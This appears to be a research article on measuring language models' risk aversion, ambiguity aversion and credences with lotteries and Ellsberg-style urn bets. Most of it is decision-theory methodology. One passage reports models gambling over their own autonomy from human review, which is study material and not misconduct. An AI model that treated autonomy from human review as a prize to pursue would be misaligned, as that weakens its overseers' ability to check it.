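The benchmark gives every probability in the question, so it does not rely on the models' stated beliefs. Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine models in 21 settings. In each, the model chose between a sure outcome and a gamble with an even chance of a better or worse one. Eight settings used tokens, with different beneficiaries and consequences. The other 13 were short scenarios about topics such as medicine, crops, computing power and an AI system's own autonomy.

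For each gamble, the researchers found the sure amount that a model valued equally and recorded where it fell between the two outcomes, from 0 at the worse outcome to 1 at the better one. A risk-neutral model scores 0.5. They used this score instead of fitting r because they saw little evidence that one utility function describes a model across settings. Prizes in different settings also differ in size and spread, so the researchers first used 16 bare dollar gambles to predict how each model would respond to the numbers alone. The effect of the setting is the gap between the predicted score and the actual one.

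The setting had almost no effect on several models' risk aversion. It never clearly changed Claude Sonnet 5's, and it changed that of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro only in a scenario about a pension fund. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the 13 scenarios, by as much as 0.44 when the prize was its own autonomy. Llama 4 Maverick became less cautious in all 21 settings. Changing only the prize's name from dollars to tokens made Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 less risk averse.

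A habit of calculating expected values probably explains much of the stability across scenarios. Among answers that chose the option with the higher expected value, GPT-4o ignored the scenario 35% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 93% of the time. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice. Every gamble had 50-50 odds, so the benchmark can't show whether a model is equally cautious at other odds.

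In the pension scenario, the estimate of risk aversion depends on whether the prize is the annual return or final wealth. One fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, with equal chances, and the other pays a sure return. A model that is indifferent at 7% looks risk neutral, because 7% is the average of the two rates. But a dollar grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%, and the average, $2.16, is what a steady 8% would produce. If the prize is final wealth, indifference at 7% therefore implies risk aversion, with an r of exactly 0.9. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did the calculation with final wealth, so a researcher can't assume that a model treats the annual rate as the prize.

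### Attitude to risk or the usefulness of more

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's choices between gambles over any good reflect both its attitude to risk and how useful it finds more of that good. Someone who takes a small sure sum over a chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have no use for the larger sum.

Claude Opus 5's answers about autonomy are an extreme case. It chose being allowed to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over an even chance of 80 or 10. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If it does not prefer more autonomy to less, the choice reveals little about its attitude to risk, and an r fitted to it would be meaningless.

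The correction can often work without separating the two influences. Suppose a model is risk neutral over dollars but finds each extra hour of computing time less useful than the last, so that it values 100 hours at $100, 36 hours at $60 and 25 hours at $50. It is then indifferent between 25 hours and an even chance of 100 hours, which gives r = 0.5 over hours, although r is 0 over dollars. If it is also indifferent between 36 hours and an event bet that pays 100 hours, its credence in the event is 0.60. Estimating r from lotteries that pay in hours gives this credence, while estimating it from lotteries that pay in dollars would give 0.36.

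A researcher who asks what the hours are worth in dollars can then use dollar lotteries only if the model treats equally good prizes alike when they are part of a gamble. Expected utility theory requires this, but *Pure Risk* (Dillenberger and Lu, 2026) develops a theory that does not. In its example, a traveller finds a trip to Rome as good as $3,000, New York as good as $2,950 and Barcelona as good as $2,800. The traveller is risk neutral over money, so an even chance of Rome or Barcelona should be worth $2,900, less than New York. A traveller who enjoys uncertainty about cities might still prefer the gamble.

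Dillenberger and Lu call this a difference in pure risk aversion, because the value of receiving each prize for certain stays the same. They also cite an experiment by DeJarnette in which people were considerably more risk averse with Amazon credit than with goods of equal monetary value.

In their theory, prizes fall into domains, and people follow expected utility within each one. The domains are inferred from a person's choices and may not match everyday labels. The traveller might put mountain holidays in the same domain as money but city trips in another. An estimate of risk aversion carries over only between prizes in the same domain. A simple check for a language model, once its answers rank 100 hours and $100 as equally good, is to have it choose between an even chance of 100 hours or nothing and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it prefers one gamble, risk aversion estimated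 from dollar lotteries cannot be used to correct bets that pay in hours. Estimates from lotteries in hours still can, because the theory retains expected utility within a domain.

### Matching the lotteries to the bets

The most important thing to hold fixed between the two blocks is therefore the prize, including its unit and who receives it. If a bet about a patient pays money, the lotteries should pay money too. If the aim is to find the credence behind a treatment decision, both blocks should offer health outcomes.

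The lottery and event blocks should also share the same best and worst outcomes. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a treatment gives patients either 15 or 2 more years of life. The lottery block could offer these outcomes with stated chances, and the event block could make them depend on whether the patient has a certain form of the disease. Power utility is awkward here because it is unclear whether to count years from zero or from the patient's present age. Matching the event bet to a stated chance avoids this problem because, as in the earlier correction, it needs no utility function. If the model values a sure 7 years the same as the event bet, and the same as a 60% chance of 15 years and a 40% chance of 2, its credence that the event bet will give 15 years is 0.60.

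The lotteries should also be set in the same medical scenario, with the model in the same role. A money lottery with no scenario may be good enough for a model that treats every scenario as arithmetic, but the pension fund case shows that even such a model can make an exception. Testing for an exception takes only a few lotteries in the new setting.

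## From known odds to unknown odds: choices between urns

Even when the lotteries and the event bets have the same prize, scenario and prompt, only the lotteries come with stated chances. The correction assumes that this difference does not affect the choice. People often violate that assumption, and several experiments suggest that language models do too, although the experiments don't show how large the effect is.

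### Ellsberg's two urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn has that colour. As *Risk, ambiguity and quantum decision theory* (2007) recounts, most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer the urn with the known mix.

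Expected utility cannot explain this pattern. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn must have a credence below 0.5 in drawing red from the unknown one. If they also prefer the known urn for black, their credence in drawing black from the unknown urn must be below 0.5 too. The two credences then add up to less than 1, but they should add up to 1 because the ball must be red or black. Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, so the curvature of the utility function cancels out.

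Ambiguity aversion is economists' term for a dislike of unknown chances. *Risk, ambiguity and quantum decision theory* describes it as a reluctance to act on knowledge that people recognize as inferior only when they compare it with something they know better. If language models are similar, their aversion could depend on whether a question mentions known and unknown chances together.

### Where the difference lies in people

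Ambiguity aversion could affect the value people place on money or the weight they give to a chance. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, measured both. They describe a bet that pays x if event E happens and a smaller amount y otherwise by:

value = W(E) × u(x) + (1 − W(E)) × u(y)

Here W(E) is the person's willingness to bet on E. Rank-dependent utility has the same form, but in this model the weight can also depend on the source of the uncertainty, such as a particular urn or the stock market. Two events with the same credence can then have different weights if they come from different sources.

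The experiment gave 67 students two urns of eight balls each. The known urn held one ball of each of eight colours. The unknown urn used the same colours, but some might appear several times and others not at all. For each urn, the students valued seven bets on the same four colours, with prizes between €0 and €25. Since only the prizes changed, the researchers could estimate the utility function separately from the weight students gave to drawing one of those four colours. The students then valued bets on other numbers of colours, which gave the weights for those events.

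Utility was about the same for both urns, but the weights differed. The median exponents of the power function were 1.05 for the known urn and 1.09 for the unknown one, so r was about −0.05 and −0.09, and neither differed significantly from zero. The last column of the table shows the result a researcher would get by correcting each bet on the unknown urn to the known chance with the same weight. These values are approximate because they are interpolated between median weights.

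| Colours that win | Credence | Weight, known urn | Weight, unknown urn | Credence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The correction would understate high credences by five to eight percentage points. At chances of one half or less, the two urns did not differ significantly. A general dislike of unknown odds would lower every weight, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The students were also less sensitive to differences in likelihood when the odds were unknown, which raises the weights of unlikely events and lowers those of likely ones. For unlikely events, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The students varied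 a lot, and some preferred the unknown urn.

Urns are convenient because we can infer people's credences from the symmetry, whereas we have no comparable way to infer how likely someone thinks a bill is to pass. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, introduced separate indexes of ambiguity aversion and insensitivity that work even when the beliefs are unknown. In their experiment, time pressure increased insensitivity but not aversion, which is another reason to treat ambiguity attitude as at least two numbers.

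### Language models choose the known urn

Older language models show Ellsberg's pattern clearly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put two of Ellsberg's questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2023 or 2024. The models had to choose between the known and the unknown urn for a bet on red in one question and for a bet on black in the other. Each model answered 100 times, and every answer was ambiguity averse. Testing both colours matters because a model that preferred the known urn only for red might simply expect more black balls in the unknown urn.

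The models may have learned the usual human answer from their training data, since Ellsberg's urns are a textbook example. An attitude learned this way might not extend to a bet on a bill in Congress.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families choose between two urns. The known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball won the prize from either urn, and the researchers varied the prize and randomised the order of the options. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. Olmo 3 7B Instruct mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem indifferent between the urns. Qwen3 8B chose erratically, and its choices depended on whether it reasoned first.

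The same study found that Qwen3 4B, when it reasoned, was close to risk neutral in lotteries with stated chances and weighted those chances almost accurately. A researcher who measured its risk attitude this way would therefore make almost no correction to its bets on events, and would count any dislike of unknown odds as part of its credence.

However, a model may choose the known urn nearly every time even if it dislikes the unknown one only slightly. If its credence in red is 0.5, the two urns are equally good, so even a slight preference can decide the choice. Under the logit rule with a choice sensitivity of λ = 100, a model picks the known urn 95% of the time if it treats the unknown one as a 47% chance. With λ = 10, it would have to treat the unknown urn as a 21% chance to pick the known one that often. To measure the dislike, a researcher would have to reduce the number of red balls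 in the known urn to 24, then 23 and so on, until the model switched. Neither study did this.

### Words in place of numbers

Phrases such as "likely" are less precise than numbers but still give the model some information about the odds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested seven models on 14 such phrases. Each model chose between a numerical chance of $100 and a chance described only by a phrase. The researchers varied the numerical chance from 5% to 95% and looked for the value at which the model switched from one option to the other.

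The table shows the switching points, in percent, for three phrases. The first row gives the probabilities that people assigned to the phrases in an earlier study, which did not ask them to bet.

| Model | "very likely" | "very unlikely" | Total | "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0 | 31.3 | 89 | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1 | 29.5 | 93 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 18.4 | 85 | 4.5 |
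| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.1 | 10.9 | 65 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.8 | 2.8 | 86 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.8 | 2.6 | 70 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3 | 2.5 | 55 | 3.6 |

The chances people assign to "very likely" and "very unlikely" add up to 100%, as they would for an event and its opposite, but for every model the total is lower. We would expect this if the models disliked vague chances, but they may also understand the phrases differently from people. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a "possible" win. They may dislike vagueness or take "possible" to mean only that the chance is above zero. Since 5% was the lowest chance on offer, a figure below 5 shows only that the model already preferred the stated chance at 5%.

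For five of the models, the researchers then replaced the numbers in a set of 35 lottery choices with phrases, using the switching points to find phrases that roughly matched. They asked each question 256 times and fitted a risk attitude to the answers. Qwen2.5 32B had an r of 0.40 with numbers and between 0.35 and 0.44 with phrases, depending on which options used them. Mistral 7B's r was 0.47 with numbers and between 0.43 and 0.62 with phrases. For Mistral, the $36 answer would imply a credence of 0.58 using the r from numbers, and between 0.56 and 0.68 using those from phrases. Wang and colleagues regard the curvature as relatively stable for most models.

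The weighting of chances changed more. In Mistral's fitted values, a 10% chance had a weight of 0.19 when the lotteries used numbers and 0.04 when phrases described the riskier option. The result was similar for the students who chose between urns. Their utility stayed the same while their weights changed.

The resemblance may be partly an artifact of the method, because the statistical model has no parameter for choice sensitivity. If phrases make a language model's answers less consistent, the fit can account for this only by changing the other parameters. A higher r, for example, shrinks the differences in utility and so predicts more random choices. The matches were also rough. For Llama 3.1 8B, the phrases that replaced 10% and 90% corresponded to 26% and 74%, after the researchers rescaled the two estimates to add up to 100%. Qwen2.5 7B's estimates with phrases mean very little, since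 the fitted model predicted its choices barely better than chance.

### How a dislike of unknown odds becomes a low credence

In a bet that pays $100 or nothing, correcting for r, even with a perfect estimate, gives only W(E), the willingness to bet, which is then mislabeled as the credence.

Helzner notes that a dislike of unknown odds can look like pessimism in a statistical model with no separate term for ambiguity. If no set of beliefs can reproduce the choices, the model treats the mismatch as noise, which lowers the estimate of choice sensitivity.

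One theory that does have a separate term is maxmin expected utility, in which the chooser considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the worst of them. Suppose a model thinks the chance of red is between 0.35 and 0.65. It then values a bet on either color as if the chance of winning were 0.35. A researcher who offered only the bet on red would conclude that the model thinks black is more likely.

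### Betting on an event and its opposite

A simple check is to offer bets on both sides. Suppose the lotteries give r = 0.5. In separate questions, the model values $100 if a bill passes at $25, and $100 if it does not pass at $12.25. The corrected credences are:

- 0.25^0.5 = 0.50 that the bill passes
- 0.1225^0.5 = 0.35 that it does not

The two credences total 0.85 when they should total 1. The model may dislike unknown odds, or it may be more risk averse in these bets than in the lotteries. Under the second explanation, solving 0.25^(1-r) + 0.1225^(1-r) = 1 gives r of about 0.60 and credences of 0.57 and 0.43.

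We can't tell from these two bets which explanation is right, because they give us two answers and there are three unknowns: the credence, the curvature in event bets and the dislike of unknown odds. Changing the prize does not help under power utility, and neither does adding more events. A model with r = 0.5 that gives an event with credence p a weight of p^1.24 would value every $100-or-nothing bet the same way as a model with r = 0.60 and no dislike of unknown odds.

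A total below 1 could also mean that the credences themselves are inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar found that models can give incoherent probabilities for related events even when no bet is involved. Asking for the probability of each side in its own context window would help detect this.

The explanations sometimes give similar credences. If the dislike lowers both weights by the same amount, the credence that the bill passes is 0.50 + 0.075, or about 0.58. If it lowers them in the same proportion, the credence is 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. If the explanation is extra curvature, the credence is 0.57. All three are well above the 0.50 that a researcher would report after offering only one side of the bet.

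Insensitivity to likelihood is a bigger problem. Suppose the weight is 0.175 + 0.5p, so that it rises only half as fast as the credence. Weights of 0.50 and 0.35 then imply credences of 0.65 and 0.35. The weights can also add up to 1 when they are far from the credences. If the weight is 0.25 + 0.5p, credences of 0.80 and 0.20 produce weights of 0.65 and 0.35. A battery would then pass the check but give 0.65 for the first credence, which is 15 points too low.

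### Choices that can separate the explanations

To separate curvature from a dislike of unknown odds, the researcher can ask which stated chance of $100, rather than which sure sum, is as attractive as the event bet, as in the matching procedure described earlier. Both options pay $100 or nothing, so curvature cancels out, as it does with Ellsberg's urns. The matching chances will be 0.57 and 0.43 if extra curvature caused the low total, but still 0.50 and 0.35 if the cause was a dislike of unknown odds. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* proves that matching chances capture ambiguity attitudes and uses them to measure those attitudes in a survey.

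The matching question puts known and unknown chances side by side, which may itself provoke the aversion. A researcher can avoid this by keeping the sure sums and raising the losing payoff. Suppose the bet pays $100 if the bill passes and $25 if it does not. The model values this bet at $56 if r = 0.5 and the weight is 0.50, and at about $60 if r = 0.60 and the credence is 0.57. The gap is small, so this test needs a model with a clear switching point. The test works because raising the losing payoff above zero changes how curvature affects the bet's value without changing the event, much as varying the prizes did in the students' bets on urns.

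Measuring insensitivity takes at least three events. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) uses sets of events whose unknown beliefs cancel out, the simplest being an event and its opposite. Suppose that a bill can pass by June, pass later or fail, and that the matching chance for an event is c + s × p, where p is the model's credence in the event and c and s describe the model's ambiguity attitude. The three credences add up to 1, so the matching chances for the single events add up to 3c + s. The matching chances for the three pairs (such as "passes later or fails") add up to 3c + 2s. Subtracting the first total from the second gives s, whatever the credences are.

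For example, a model with credences of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, c = 0.075 and s = 0.7 has these matching chances:

| Event | Single event | Its opposite (the other two) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes by June | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Passes later | 0.285 | 0.565 |
| Fails | 0.215 | 0.635 |
| Total | 0.925 | 1.625 |

The difference between the totals is s = 0.7, so c = (0.925 − 0.7)/3 = 0.075. The credence that the bill passes by June is then (0.425 − 0.075)/0.7 = 0.50, whereas the usual correction would have given 0.425. Because there are six answers and only four unknowns, the researcher can also test whether the straight line fits. It may not fit well for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible.

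For a quantity such as a temperature or a date, a researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by comparing unknown chances only with each other. Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 62 students to bet on the temperature in Paris, the temperature in a remote country and the change in the French stock index on a day three months away. For each quantity, they adjusted a threshold until the student was equally happy to bet on a result above it or below it. If the student treats all outcomes for that quantity alike, the credence on each side is 0.5, whatever the student's risk attitude or dislike of unknown odds. Splitting each half again in the same way gives four ranges, each with a credence of 0.25.

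Repeated measurements of the same threshold agreed closely, and the students' median beliefs about Paris matched the historical record well. Tests of whether the students treated outcomes from the same source alike showed a problem only for foreign temperatures with hypothetical payoffs. A researcher could ask a language model the same kind of question about when a bill will pass, as long as "never" is included as an outcome.
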